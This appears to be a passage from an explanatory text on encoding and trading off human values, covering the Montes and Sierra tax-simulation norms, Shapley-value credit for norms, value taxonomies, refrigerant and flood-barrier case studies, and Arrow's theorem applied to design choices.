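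| Redistribution | The share of the common fund that each group receives | Five shares that add up to 100% |
| Detection | The chance of catching an evader | 0–50% |
| Fine | The extra fraction that a caught evader pays on top of the tax | 0–100% |

The fund grows by 5% before the program pays it out, and the members of a group split their group's share equally.

Montes and Sierra measure equality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 if one person has everything. The equality score is 1 − 2G, where G is the index. They take fairness to mean that evaders should not benefit from evasion, and score it as 2q − 1, where q is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. Both scores run from −1 to 1. The alignment of a set of norms with either value is the average score for that value after ten rounds, over 500 simulated runs.

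Montes and Sierra note that their approach departs from the definition by Sierra and colleagues in two ways. They score only the final state, and they judge it from outside, as a tax authority would, rather than by each agent's preferences. When preferences are differences between scores, the intermediate scores along a path cancel out, so both methods rank the norms in the same order if all runs have the same length and the same kind of start.

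Montes and Sierra used a genetic algorithm to find good settings for the twelve numbers. It starts with 100 random settings. To make new ones, it repeatedly picks two parents, each the better of two settings drawn at random, and blends their numbers. The five best settings in each generation survive unchanged. The search stops once a setting scores above 0.9, so the settings they call optimal score highly but aren't guaranteed to be the best.

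The table gives their results. The last column comes from a separate search for a compromise between the two values.

| | No norms | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest (%) | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
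| Detection (%) | 0 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Fine (%) | 0 | 61 | 56 | 85 |
| Equality score | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Fairness score | −0.59 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality reduce the Gini index from about 0.33 to about 0.03. They tax all groups at fairly similar rates, so the rich pay more in absolute terms. The norms then return the money in fairly even shares.

The norms for fairness put over 96% of the evaders in the poorest group, compared with about a fifth when there are no norms. Surprisingly, their detection rate and fine are almost the same as those in the norms for equality. Montes and Sierra suggest that taxes and redistribution keep the evaders poor. Evaders who escape detection rise into the upper groups, where the norms tax everyone heavily. Most of the money goes to the middle, which consists largely of honest agents. Almost none reaches the poorest group,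 so evaders who have fallen into it stay there.

Honest agents in the upper groups also pay these taxes, and many end up in the lower half of the original wealth range. This does not reduce the fairness score, which depends only on where the evaders are in the wealth distribution. A citizen who thinks fairness also means sparing the innocent would reject the result despite its score of 0.93.

### Credit for single norms

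A good overall score does not show which of the four norms produced it. Montes and Sierra work this out with the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. "Value" here means an amount of credit, not a social value.

The calculation starts from a baseline in which the norms change nothing, as in the "no norms" column above. It then switches the norms on one at a time and records how much each raises the alignment. Because the gain can depend on which norms are already on, the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. For a set N of norms,

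$$\varphi_i=\frac{1}{|N|!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\mathrm{Algn}(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-\mathrm{Algn}(B_\pi(i))\Big]$$

where π runs through the orders and B is the set of norms that come before norm i in that order. Four norms have 24 orders.

Suppose a system has two norms, detection and a fine. Suppose also that detection alone raises fairness by 0.2, the fine alone does not raise it, and both together raise it by 0.6. Detection adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.4. The fine adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.2. The credits add up to the total improvement of 0.6.

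In the tax game, the credits were as follows:

| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Total improvement over no norms | 0.61 | 1.52 |

Montes and Sierra conclude from the equality column that wealth becomes more equal mainly when the authority collects taxes, before it pays the money back. This is probably a misreading. A tax at the same rate for everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, just as the flat tax in the prisoner's dilemma left the players' relative gains unchanged. The index falls because the authority returns the money in roughly equal amounts. But the baseline already divides the fund into five equal shares, so adding the redistribution norm changes little, and collection gets the credit because it puts money into the fund. Redistribution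 would have received much more credit if the baseline had returned to each group what it had paid in. Montes and Sierra have no general method for choosing a baseline, so interpreting these credits requires checking what "absent" means for each norm.

The fairness column is easier to accept. Collecting taxes without catching evaders makes them richer than everybody else, which may be why collection gets the least credit. Montes and Sierra also found that adding a norm to part of this system can lower its alignment. A credit near zero therefore does not prove that a norm has no effect, since the norm may raise alignment in some combinations and lower it in others.

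### Compatible values

Montes and Sierra call two values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. The highest such d is the lower of the two alignments. Equality and fairness are compatible up to degree −0.28 under the norms for equality, and up to degree 0.60 under the norms for fairness.

The researchers found the compromise in the last column by searching for the norms with the highest d, and it scored 0.74 on both values. An earlier search, which maximised the product of the two scores, gave 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness. The compromise has the harshest fine of all, and its population splits into two narrow bands of wealth, one above 50 and one below, with all the evaders in the lower band. Its Gini index is only 0.13, though many people would hesitate to call a society of two classes equal.

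Montes and Sierra report that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness partly serves equality. But their later baseline figures suggest that pursuing either value improves the other by about the same amount. Without any norms, fairness is −0.59, and the norms for equality raise it by 0.31. The norms for fairness raise equality by 0.26. The values seem to conflict because fairness starts so much lower than equality.

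Compatibility also depends on which norms are available. If the authority could catch more than half of the evaders in each round, a better compromise might exist. The measure therefore describes how compatible two values are within one family of norms, and a low score may be a reason to look for other norms before giving up on either value.

The game is not meant to represent real tax policy. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) brought the approach closer to practice in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*. With help from specialised charities, they classified policies as discriminating against the poor or not, then used an agent-based model to observe how the policies affected wealth inequality. Osman (2025) reports in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that the discriminatory policies led to greater inequality. The study combines both ways of encoding values, since experts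 labelled the policies and a simulation measured their effects.

### From an abstract value to a formula

Somebody still has to get from a word such as "fairness" to something a program can compute. Van de Poel's values hierarchy does this for the designers of a product. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, propose a similar structure for programs to reason with, which they call a value taxonomy. It has three parts:

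- Nodes stand for concepts. Some are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and others are properties that a program can check.
- Links lead from general concepts to more specific ones, without loops. A concept can have several parents, so "equal treatment" can fall under both equality and social justice. Properties have nothing below them.
- Numbers give the importance of each node. The importance of a general concept must be an average of the importance of the concepts directly below it.

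Their example is uHelp, a phone app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they did not want members who asked for help and never offered any. Volunteers who supported older people could not use this definition, since the older people mostly asked for help without offering it. They wanted a balanced division of labour among the volunteers instead. Osman and d'Inverno place both meanings under "fairness" and connect each to properties:

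- p1 compares a member's requests with the member's offers of help.
- p2 compares the requests with the times the member was actually chosen to help.
- p3 requires that the tasks be spread evenly over the volunteers.

In this hypothetical example, the app starts with p2 and adds p1 later, after some members who often volunteer but are never chosen are barred from asking for help.

Each group keeps the same taxonomy but decides how important each property is, on a scale from −1 to 1. The volunteers for older people give p1 and p2 an importance of 0 and p3 an importance of 0.9. The mothers, who like the new idea, settle on 0.8 for p1, 0 for p2 and 0.7 for p3.

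Osman and d'Inverno score a community's behaviour by multiplying the degree to which it satisfies each relevant property by that property's importance, adding the results and dividing by the number of properties. In their example, p1 has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and p3 has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475, out of a maximum of 0.75 with these weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead would make the maximum 1 for every community, so communities with different weights would be easier to compare.

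*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) places the link between a value and its measure inside the agents. It treats a value as constant, but the goals that value gives an agent vary with context. For example, gender equality at work becomes the goal of equal pay and advancement for equal work, while at home it becomes the goal of dividing the chores evenly.

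An agent can meet such a goal to varying degrees, and each goal has a threshold that reflects the value's importance. The more an agent cares about economic equality, for example, the lower the Gini index must be before it stops acting. Thresholds also resolve the objection by Wyner and colleagues that labels cannot represent a value as already satisfied, because an agent can stop once it reaches the threshold.

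Under this proposal, people write the goals and the agents choose the norms. Each agent works out or simulates what a norm would lead to and checks the outcome against its goals. The agents then vote or negotiate. Montes and colleagues present this as a research programme and report no experiment.

### Scoring the delivery fleet

The invented delivery fleet already has an indicator for each value. The city can put the two indicators on a common scale by giving the worst rule on each indicator 0 and the best rule 1, and placing the remaining rule in proportion. Rule C (the ring road in school hours only) uses 2.3 kWh per trip, between 2.0 for rule A (always the short road) and 3.0 for rule B (always the ring road). Its sustainability score is (3.0 − 2.3) / (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.7. It leads to 3 near-misses per 10,000 trips, between 2 for B and 8 for A, so its safety score is (8 − 3) / (8 − 2) =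 0.83.

| Rule | Sustainability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.83 |

Rule C, which the labels described poorly, now scores close to the better rule on each value. Whether it is the best choice overall depends on how the city combines the two scores.

A weakness of the scale is that 0 and 1 mark the worst and best of the rules under consideration, so they do not mean "dangerous" and "safe". If the city were considering only A and B, their safety scores would be 0 and 1 whether B led to 2 near-misses or 7, so the scores would show only which rule was safer, not by how much. Adding a very dangerous fourth rule would raise the safety scores of A and C without making either of them safer. The city can avoid these problems by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, as Montes and Sierra did by using an index whose extremes have a meaning that does not depend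 on the rules being compared.

The choice of indicator matters even more. Vehicles travel faster on the ring road, so a near-miss there could easily have been a fatal crash. Suppose the city therefore counts each near-miss on the ring road five times. Rule B's 2 near-misses then count as 10, against 8 for rule A, so the short road past the school ranks as the safer route even though the vehicles' behaviour has not changed.

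Rule C's new figure depends on where its 3 near-misses happened, which the table does not show, but it can be roughly estimated. If a trip on each road always uses the same energy, an average of 2.3 kWh means that 30% of trips use the ring road. If near-misses there are equally likely at all hours, the ring road accounts for about 0.6 of the 3. The weighted total is then 0.6 × 5 + 2.4 = 5.4, which would make C the safest rule. To measure the total instead of estimating it, the city would have to log where every near-miss happens.

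### Can inspection make up for the assumptions?

Scores like these can look more objective than they are. They depend on how the designer expects agents to behave and on which indicator represents the value, and changing either one can reverse a ranking.

The tax game is vulnerable on both counts. Its evaders keep evading although they face a 45% chance of detection in every round, and its honest agents keep paying even when the tax takes 72% of their wealth. In reality, some evaders would stop and some honest people would start to evade. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on the make-up of the society, but they set the number of evaders arbitrarily at ten and tested no other number. As for the indicator, Osman mentions the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index among many formulas for income inequality alone. The Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest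 tenth by that of the poorest 40%, so transfers within the half of the population in between can change the Gini index without changing the Palma ratio.

Defenders of the approach can reply that both choices are at least open to inspection. Anyone who doubts a score can read the formula, change an assumption and run the simulation again, whereas someone who doubts the label "safety" on rule B can only ask the person who attached it. Montes and Sierra have published their code, so a sceptic could replace the ten evaders with thirty.

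Inspecting a value's formula can reveal mistakes. Osman and d'Inverno intend property p1 to express that members should not ask for more help than they offer. Their formula, however, requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises as the ratio rises. Taken literally, it would rate the members who ask for the most help relative to what they offer as the fairest. The companion paper, Osman and d'Inverno (2023), *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, states the inequality correctly, limiting requests to 125% of the help a member has given. Using only the label "fairness" would have avoided the error, but readers could not have seen what Osman and d'Inverno meant by it.

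The same case shows how much the reply depends on somebody checking, since the faulty formula is still in the February 2026 version. The people whose values are at stake may also be unable to check the details. Osman and d'Inverno expect ordinary users to approve or reject parts of a taxonomy, but not to examine the importance of every node or the exact links between nodes. They would rather have programs learn much of this from people and ask them for corrections.

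An automated search for high scores can select norms that cause harm the formula doesn't measure. The norms selected for fairness, for example, impoverished honest agents. Few readers would predict this from the fairness formula, which is short and looks harmless. Montes and Sierra noticed the harm when they plotted the agents' final wealth. Designers therefore need to examine how the chosen norms affect everyone, including people the formula doesn't cover.

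Assumptions about behaviour are easier to test than the indicator. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recommends using mathematical models that need little computation to find out which design choices matter, and then more computationally demanding simulations with language-model agents for realism. The city could also try each rule for a month and compare the predicted near-misses with the recorded ones. A trial cannot settle the indicator in the same way. The city can learn from vehicle logs how fast the vehicles were going, and from accident statistics how often crashes at that speed are fatal. But whether a near-miss on the ring road should count five times or twice also depends on how much worse the city considers a death than an injury.

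## When safety and sustainability conflict

Even after a city decides how to measure safety and sustainability, there may be no rule that is best for both. In the invented delivery fleet, rule A (always take the short road past the school) uses the least energy, while rule B (always take the ring road) leads to the fewest near-misses. More careful counting would not remove this conflict. Engineers have faced the same conflict in refrigerators, flood defences and cars, and some found ways to ease it.

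### What counts as a value conflict

Van de Poel defines a value conflict by three conditions:

- Someone has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
- The best option by one of these values is not the best by another.
- No value trumps all the others. A value trumps another if even a tiny amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other.

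If one option were best by every value, the chooser could take it. If one value trumped the rest, the chooser could compare the options by that value and use the others only to break ties. The dictionary method of Serramia and colleagues works much like this, so an authority that accepts its results has no value conflict in van de Poel's sense. Whether a choice is a value conflict therefore depends on the chooser's value system as well as on the options.

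The definition covers small conflicts as well as large ones. Two options meet it even if they differ by only a fraction of a kilowatt-hour and a single near-miss.

A woman who lives alone and needs an armchair has a value conflict if the most comfortable chair is not the most sustainable one and she cares about both. She has no duty to buy either chair, no rule restricts her, and nobody disagrees with her. Three other situations often accompany value conflicts but can also occur without them:

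- A moral dilemma consists of two incompatible oughts. The philosopher Bernard Williams described it as a case in which someone ought to do one thing, ought to do another, and cannot do both. A passer-by who can pull only one of two drowning strangers from a river is in a dilemma. Only one value, life, is at stake, and neither rescue is better by it.
- A norm conflict consists of two rules that an agent cannot both obey. Suppose an old rule tells a warehouse robot to park facing the wall and a newer one tells it to park facing the aisle. The robot has to break one of them, even if no value depends on which way it faces.
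- A disagreement needs at least two people, neither of whom has to feel torn. In the Dutch debate about shale gas, supporters argued that gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal, and opponents that new gas reserves would delay the move to renewable energy. Dignum, Correljé and colleagues (2015), in *Contested Technologies and Design for Values*, sorted 97 arguments from this debate and found that both sides held the same values, sustainability among them, but read them differently.

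Van de Poel gives two reasons why a value conflict need not be a moral dilemma. What someone ought to do depends on all the relevant considerations, so a single value decides the matter only if it overrides the rest. An option can also be the best by some value without anyone having a duty to choose it.

A dilemma arises when each value creates an obligation and no option meets every obligation. Suppose the city owed the schoolchildren's parents a limit of 2 near-misses per 10,000 trips and owed other residents a limit of 2.5 kWh per trip. None of the fleet's three rules meets both limits, so the city would be in a dilemma until it found a fourth rule that did.

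### The search for a refrigerant

A refrigerator cools by pumping a fluid, the refrigerant, around a closed circuit. The refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates inside the cabinet and releases that heat as it condenses outside. The first affordable household models, in the 1920s, used toxic refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFC-12, which replaced them in the 1930s, was neither flammable nor very toxic.

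*(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020) recounts how chemists discovered in the 1970s that CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFC production, and later amendments ended it.

The obvious substitutes for CFCs were closely related compounds. A CFC is a molecule such as methane or ethane in which chlorine and fluorine have replaced the hydrogen. Van de Poel (2001), in *Investigating Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, describes the trade-off among these compounds. Fewer chlorine atoms generally mean less damage to ozone, and fewer fluorine atoms mean less global warming. But a chemist who removes both has to replace them with hydrogen. Hydrogen makes the refrigerant react more easily with other molecules, which shortens its life in the atmosphere but also makes it flammable.

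The table compares CFC-12 with three of its candidate replacements. Ozone depletion potential (ODP) measures damage to ozone relative to a related compound, CFC-11. Global warming potential (GWP) measures warming over 100 years relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide.

| Refrigerant | Places filled by hydrogen | ODP | GWP | Toxicity class | Flammability class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 0 of 4 | 1 | 8,500 | A | 1 |
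| HFC-134a | 2 of 6 | 0 | 1,300 | A | 1 |
| HFC-152a | 4 of 6 | 0 | 140 | A | 2 |
| Isobutane | 10 of 10 | 0 | 3 | A | 3 |

The GWP of isobutane comes from van de Poel's slides *New coolants*, and the other three values come from his article. Estimates have changed over the years (McLinden and Huber give 10,200 for CFC-12), but the order of the four stays the same.

The classes come from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and refrigeration. Class 1 refrigerants do not spread a flame, and class 3 refrigerants burn most readily. For toxicity, A means lower and B means higher, although some accounts of this case swap the two letters. ASHRAE's *Proposed Addendum aa to Standard 34-2022, Designation and Safety Classification of Refrigerants* (2024) quotes the rule it would replace, which puts a refrigerant in class A if its occupational exposure limit, roughly the concentration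 workers can breathe day after day, is at least 400 parts per million. All four fluids in the table are class A, so swapping the letters would wrongly make them all toxic. Since their toxicity class is the same, the choice is between fire risk and global warming.

In 1987 Mark McLinden and David Didion, engineers at the US National Bureau of Standards, drew this trade-off as a triangle. Methane or ethane was at the top, and each step down replaced one hydrogen atom with chlorine or fluorine. They shaded the regions where the compounds were too flammable, too toxic or too long-lived. The blank area in the middle contained the compounds they considered acceptable.

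Of the four fluids in the table, only HFC-134a meets their limits. CFC-12 has no hydrogen and lasts too long in the atmosphere, while HFC-152a and isobutane have so much hydrogen that they burn. The blank area originally also held compounds with both hydrogen and chlorine, but the Montreal Protocol later covered those too. According to McLinden and Huber, that left only HFC-134a and HFC-125 as nonflammable fluids of low toxicity that do not harm ozone.

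McLinden and Didion (1988), in *Search for Alternative Refrigerants*, called such trade-offs inevitable and found that they vary systematically with the structure of the molecule. Van de Poel accepts the pattern but points out that the edges of the blank area were value judgements. Chemistry determines how flammability rises with hydrogen, but people have to decide how much warming to accept for a coolant that cannot burn. The engineers took the non-flammability requirement from an existing ASHRAE safety code, and their limit on atmospheric life was lenient enough to allow a gas that warms the planet 1,300 times as much as carbon dioxide.

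Chemical companies also had a commercial interest in HFC-134a, because it was expensive and they could patent parts of its production. By the time refrigerator makers became interested in alternatives, much of the research on HFC-134a was already complete.

Greenpeace wanted a different balance, and in the early 1990s it persuaded Foron, a refrigerator maker in the former East Germany, to develop a model with a hydrocarbon coolant, the Greenfreeze. By August 1992 the two had collected more than 50,000 orders. Within months the main German manufacturers switched to isobutane, and in December the German authorities certified the Greenfreeze as safe. They could do so because safety had come to mean a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, which design can reduce, rather than a nonflammable coolant.

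GWP leaves out the warming caused by generating a refrigerator's electricity, which is usually greater than the warming caused by its leaking coolant. Van de Poel notes that a coolant with a lower GWP but a higher electricity use may look better over 20 years and worse over 500, because the leaked gas matters most in the early decades. Counting electricity use would not have strengthened the case for HFC-134a, however, since refrigerators with isobutane seem to be at least as efficient.

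### The conflict returns in cars

HFC-134a also replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners. McLinden and Huber describe the new generation of refrigerants as entirely satisfactory and say that in the end it required no sacrifice of safety, but this was true only as long as HFC-134a's GWP of 1,300 seemed low enough. A 2006 European directive set a GWP limit of 150 for refrigerants in car air conditioners, which newly approved car models had to meet from 2013. HFC-134a's GWP is almost nine times that limit.

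The chemical industry offered HFO-1234yf, a fluid whose molecules contain a carbon-carbon double bond. *Repurposing of F-gases* explains that this bond makes such molecules more reactive, so they break down quickly and have a global warming potential (GWP) below 1. Adding hydrogen is therefore no longer the only way to shorten a molecule's life, but HFO-1234yf is still mildly flammable.

In 2012 Daimler reported that the refrigerant HFO-1234yf could catch fire in a hot engine compartment. Its engineers had injected a preheated mixture of air and refrigerant into the hottest part of an almost closed compartment, and a critic objected that this did not simulate a crash. SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, ran its own tests with eleven other manufacturers and judged the refrigerant only slightly flammable. Daimler, BMW and Audi had left that programme. The two findings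 are compatible, because Daimler showed that a fire was possible, while a safety assessment also has to estimate how often one would happen on the road.

Daimler and Volkswagen turned to carbon dioxide, which has a global warming potential of 1 by definition and does not burn. But it works at much higher pressures, so manufacturers have to redesign the whole air conditioner. A company willing to pay for the redesign mostly has to weigh safety and climate against cost, rather than against each other.

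### How much of the conflict is chemistry

The history so far could suggest that a better molecule was always one discovery away. McLinden, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants*, tested this idea for small air conditioners. They searched a database of 60 million chemical structures in four steps:

1. They kept molecules of at most 18 atoms made only of the eight elements that form suitably volatile compounds. This left 184,000.
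2. They estimated each molecule's GWP and critical temperature, above which a gas no longer condenses. Requiring a GWP below 1,000 and a suitable critical temperature left 138.
3. They removed unstable and toxic compounds, along with those that performed badly in a simulated cooling cycle. This left 27.
4. They simulated the remaining fluids in a more realistic air conditioner.

The fluids that combined good efficiency with low toxicity were all at least slightly flammable. The nonflammable ones would have required extensive redesign of the equipment. The researchers think it highly unlikely that anyone will find a better fluid, because these elements can form only a limited number of small molecules. Their estimates of global warming potential (GWP) were typically off by a factor of three, but many candidates had a GWP of around 1, so the error would not matter.

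This is good evidence that the conflict has a basis in chemistry, at least if the fluid has to work in roughly the present kind of machine. That qualification matters because carbon dioxide is an exception.

Blends allow intermediate choices, but they do not remove the conflict either. A blend's GWP is the mass-weighted average of its components' GWPs. If HFC-134a has a GWP of 1,430, a more recent estimate than the table's, a blend of 10% HFC-134a and 90% HFO-1234yf has a GWP of about 144, just under the European limit for cars. McLinden and colleagues expect blends to be either nonflammable with a GWP of around 500 or slightly flammable with a GWP of around 150.

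The Kigali Amendment of 2016 calls for an eventual 85% cut in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). McLinden and Huber calculate that the average global warming potential (GWP) of refrigerants in heating and air conditioning must therefore fall from 1,768 in 2015 to about 265, even if demand does not grow. The nonflammable blends they list, made from the leading candidate refrigerants, have GWPs of 540 or more. These blends alone cannot meet the target, so some equipment will have to use flammable refrigerants, or others such as carbon dioxide that need different machinery.

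Safety rules also affect how severe the conflict is. The current ASHRAE standard limits the amount of refrigerant so that a complete leak into an occupied room stays below a quarter of the concentration at which the gas could burn. It generally does not prescribe a class of refrigerant for each type of building, so a machine that needs little refrigerant can use a flammable one. According to McLinden and Huber, current home air conditioners need too much for this, so the conflict remains for them.

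### A barrier that closes only in storms

In 1953 a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government's response, the Delta plan, included a dam across the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the southwest of the country. From the late 1960s environmentalists opposed the dam, because without salt water and tides the estuary would lose much of its wildlife. Fishermen feared for their catch. Both groups wanted the government to raise the surrounding dikes instead and leave the estuary open.

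In June 1972 students from Delft and Wageningen proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a storm threatened. The government eventually built a barrier of this kind. The options compare roughly as follows:

| Option | Flood safety | Ecology |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent dam | Best | Worst |
| Barrier that closes in storms | Middle | Middle |
| Higher dikes, open estuary | Probably worst | Best |

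By van de Poel's definition, the value conflict remains, because a permanent dam is still best for safety and an open estuary is still best for ecology. Unlike a dam, the barrier has to close in a storm and could fail to do so. But it eases the conflict by making the loss on each side much smaller. This is possible because people need protection from the sea during rare storms, whereas the wildlife needs tides throughout the year. The original plan would have blocked the tides all year to protect against those storms.

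The hydrogen atoms in a refrigerant help it break down in the atmosphere, but they also make it flammable. Because the same molecule must serve in both situations, the refrigerator makers eased the conflict by designing the appliance so that a leak was unlikely to cause an explosion.

### Lighter cars

Dignum and colleagues use a car's weight as a typical example of conflict between safety and sustainability. A lighter car needs less fuel but protects its driver and passengers less well. They add that other materials or production methods can partly avoid the conflict, but that designers eventually have to decide how much of each value is acceptable.

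New materials can bring new risks. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* (2021), which draws on 19 interviews at Delft University of Technology, mentions the composites that make aircraft lighter and so save fuel. Engineers developed the usual tests for structural failure mainly for aluminium, and the tests do not work on composites. Until better tests exist, nobody can be sure how much less safe the lighter aircraft are.

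When the car in the example collides with another, the safety of its occupants depends partly on the weights of both cars. Suppose a car of 1,500 kg and a car of 1,000 kg collide head-on at 50 km/h each and lock together. By conservation of momentum, the wreck moves at (1,500 × 50 − 1,000 × 50) / 2,500 = 10 km/h in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car's speed changes by 40 km/h and the lighter car's by 60 km/h, so the crash is more violent for the people in the lighter car. If both cars weigh the same, each changes speed by 50 km/h, whether they weigh 1,000 kg or 1,500 kg.

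Weight thus protects a car's occupants partly by shifting harm to the people they hit. A buyer choosing a single car faces the full conflict between fuel and safety. An authority that could make all cars lighter would face a milder one, since collisions between equally light cars are no worse by this measure than collisions between equally heavy ones. Some conflict would remain because lorries would still be heavy. But part of the conflict that a buyer has to accept as fixed depends on what other drivers choose, and a norm that applies to everyone can change those choices.

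### Physics or the list of options

Van de Poel distinguishes requirements that contradict each other logically from requirements that conflict only because of what is technically possible, and thinks the second kind is more common. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* similarly describes conflicts in the meaning of values as rare, and the ideas of safety and sustainability do not conflict in this way.

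Some practical conflicts arise from physics or chemistry, so improving an option on one value makes it worse on the other whatever the designer does. The flammability of efficient, low-GWP refrigerants in ordinary air conditioners comes close to this. Other conflicts exist only among the options or rules that people have considered so far, as when participants in the Dutch debate considered only a permanent dam or no dam. Most real conflicts are partly both, and any claim that a conflict is physical assumes that some things are fixed, such as the type of machine or the weight of other people's cars.

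When the conflict comes from a short list of options, looking for another option may achieve more than debating which value matters most, but when the conflict is physical, further search mainly delays the decision. Designers often cannot tell in advance which kind of conflict they face. Failing to find a better option is only weak evidence that the conflict is physical, unless the search was nearly exhaustive, as it was with the refrigerants.

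In the invented delivery fleet, rules A and B conflict partly because both contain the word "always". Rule C, the ring road in school hours only, adds a condition, much as the students added one to the dam. By the earlier estimate, which treats the ring road as equally risky at all hours, 2.4 of rule C's 3 near-misses per 10,000 trips happen on the short road, during the 7,000 trips outside school hours. Rule A has the same 2.4, so its other 5.6 must happen during the 3,000 trips in school hours. Converting these figures to rates per 10,000 trips shows where the danger lies:

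| Time of trip | Short road | Ring road |
|---|---|---|
| School hours | 18.7 | 2 |
| Other hours | 3.4 | 2 |

The ring road takes an extra 1.0 kWh per trip at any time of day. The detour prevents almost 17 near-misses per 10,000 trips in school hours, but only 1.4 at other hours. Rule C uses the extra energy when the detour prevents the most harm, so it avoids five of the six near-misses that separate A from B while using three tenths of the extra energy.

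With the added condition, the rule can fail in a way that an unconditional rule cannot, because the vehicles have to determine when the condition holds. If the school closes early one day and the timetable in their software still lists three o'clock, they will drive past just as the children come out.

Rule C also leaves some of the conflict in place, because outside school hours the ring road is still slightly safer and the short road uses less energy. The city could add further conditions, such as a detour on evenings when the school holds events. But no wording of the rule will reduce the energy a trip on the ring road takes, so the city eventually has to decide whether preventing 1.4 near-misses is worth 10,000 kWh.

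## Methods for trading one value against another

A city choosing a rule for its delivery fleet needs a way to compare safety with sustainability. Engineers, economists and programmers have devised many methods, but each either needs more information than a city usually has or lacks a property that a sensible method would seem to need. This follows from a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

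### Values as voters

Arrow asked how a group can combine its members' rankings of some options into one ranking. The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that designers face the same problem, with values in place of people. A designer has one ranking of the options by safety and another by sustainability, and wants a single ranking that takes account of both.

Letting the majority of values decide between each pair of options can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a city is comparing three vans. From best to worst, their order is 1, 2, 3 by safety, 2, 3, 1 by sustainability and 3, 1, 2 by comfort. Van 1 beats van 2 on safety and comfort, van 2 beats van 3 on safety and sustainability, and van 3 beats van 1 on sustainability and comfort, so every van loses to another.

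Arrow showed that other methods also fail. With at least two values and three options, no method that uses only the order of the options by each value can meet all of these conditions:

- Collective rationality: the overall ranking covers every option and contains no circles.
- Unrestricted domain: the method works for any order of the options by each value.
- Pareto principle: an option that is better than another by every value also ranks higher overall.
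- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options does not depend on whether a third is on the list.
- No dictator: no single value determines the overall ranking regardless of the others.

Franssen considers all five conditions reasonable for values as well as for voters. A closely related theorem applies even if a designer needs only the best option rather than a complete ranking. The problem also remains when some values matter more than others, because the designer can count an important value several times, as if it were several voters.

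The Pareto principle has exceptions. In van de Poel's example, a designer wants a car to look as robust as it is, so a robust look is an advantage in a safe car and a drawback in an unsafe one. Van de Poel also points out that the theorem rules out a single method that works in every possible case, but a particular case can still have a sound answer.

A method can escape the theorem by using more than rankings. Van de Poel lists three kinds of measurement that would be enough:

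- Unit commensurability: gains in different values have a common unit, so the designer can tell how much safety makes up for a given loss of sustainability.
- Level commensurability: the designer can tell whether one option's safety is worse than another option's sustainability, without knowing by how much.
- Ratio measurement: each value has its own scale with a true zero, as length does, so it makes sense to call one option twice as good as another by that value. The values need no common unit.

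The two indicators for the invented delivery fleet, energy per trip and near-misses, have true zeros, so the city could multiply them for each rule and choose the rule with the lowest product. The products are 16 for rule A (the short road), 6 for rule B (the ring road) and 6.9 for rule C (the ring road in school hours only), so the city would choose B. Measuring energy in joules would not change this order. But a true zero for energy or near-misses does not give sustainability or safety a true zero, and using twice as much energy need not be twice as bad. Franssen doubts that anyone can measure value on a scale with a true zero, and van de Poel doubts that a product of safety and sustainability means anything.

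### Putting a price on both values

Cost-benefit analysis converts all gains and losses into money. Suppose electricity costs €0.25 per kWh, another invented figure. Over 10,000 trips, rule C costs €750 more than rule A and prevents five near-misses, or €150 per near-miss. Rule B costs €1,750 more than rule C and prevents one more near-miss. A city that would pay more than €150 but less than €1,750 to prevent a near-miss should choose C.

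That price is hard to find. Economists often ask people how much they would pay for a safer road or to preserve a piece of nature. People typically offer less to keep a piece of nature than they would demand as compensation for losing it, so the price depends on how the question is asked. Money also matters less to people who have more of it, so richer parents at one school may offer more than parents at another for the same protection, although their children are not worth more.

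The price of electricity has a similar weakness, because it may leave out much of the environmental damage. An analyst can add the damage separately, but much of it lies in the future, so the result depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later costs count for less. Damage of €1,000 in 50 years counts as about €610 today at a rate of 1%, but only about €230 at 3%.

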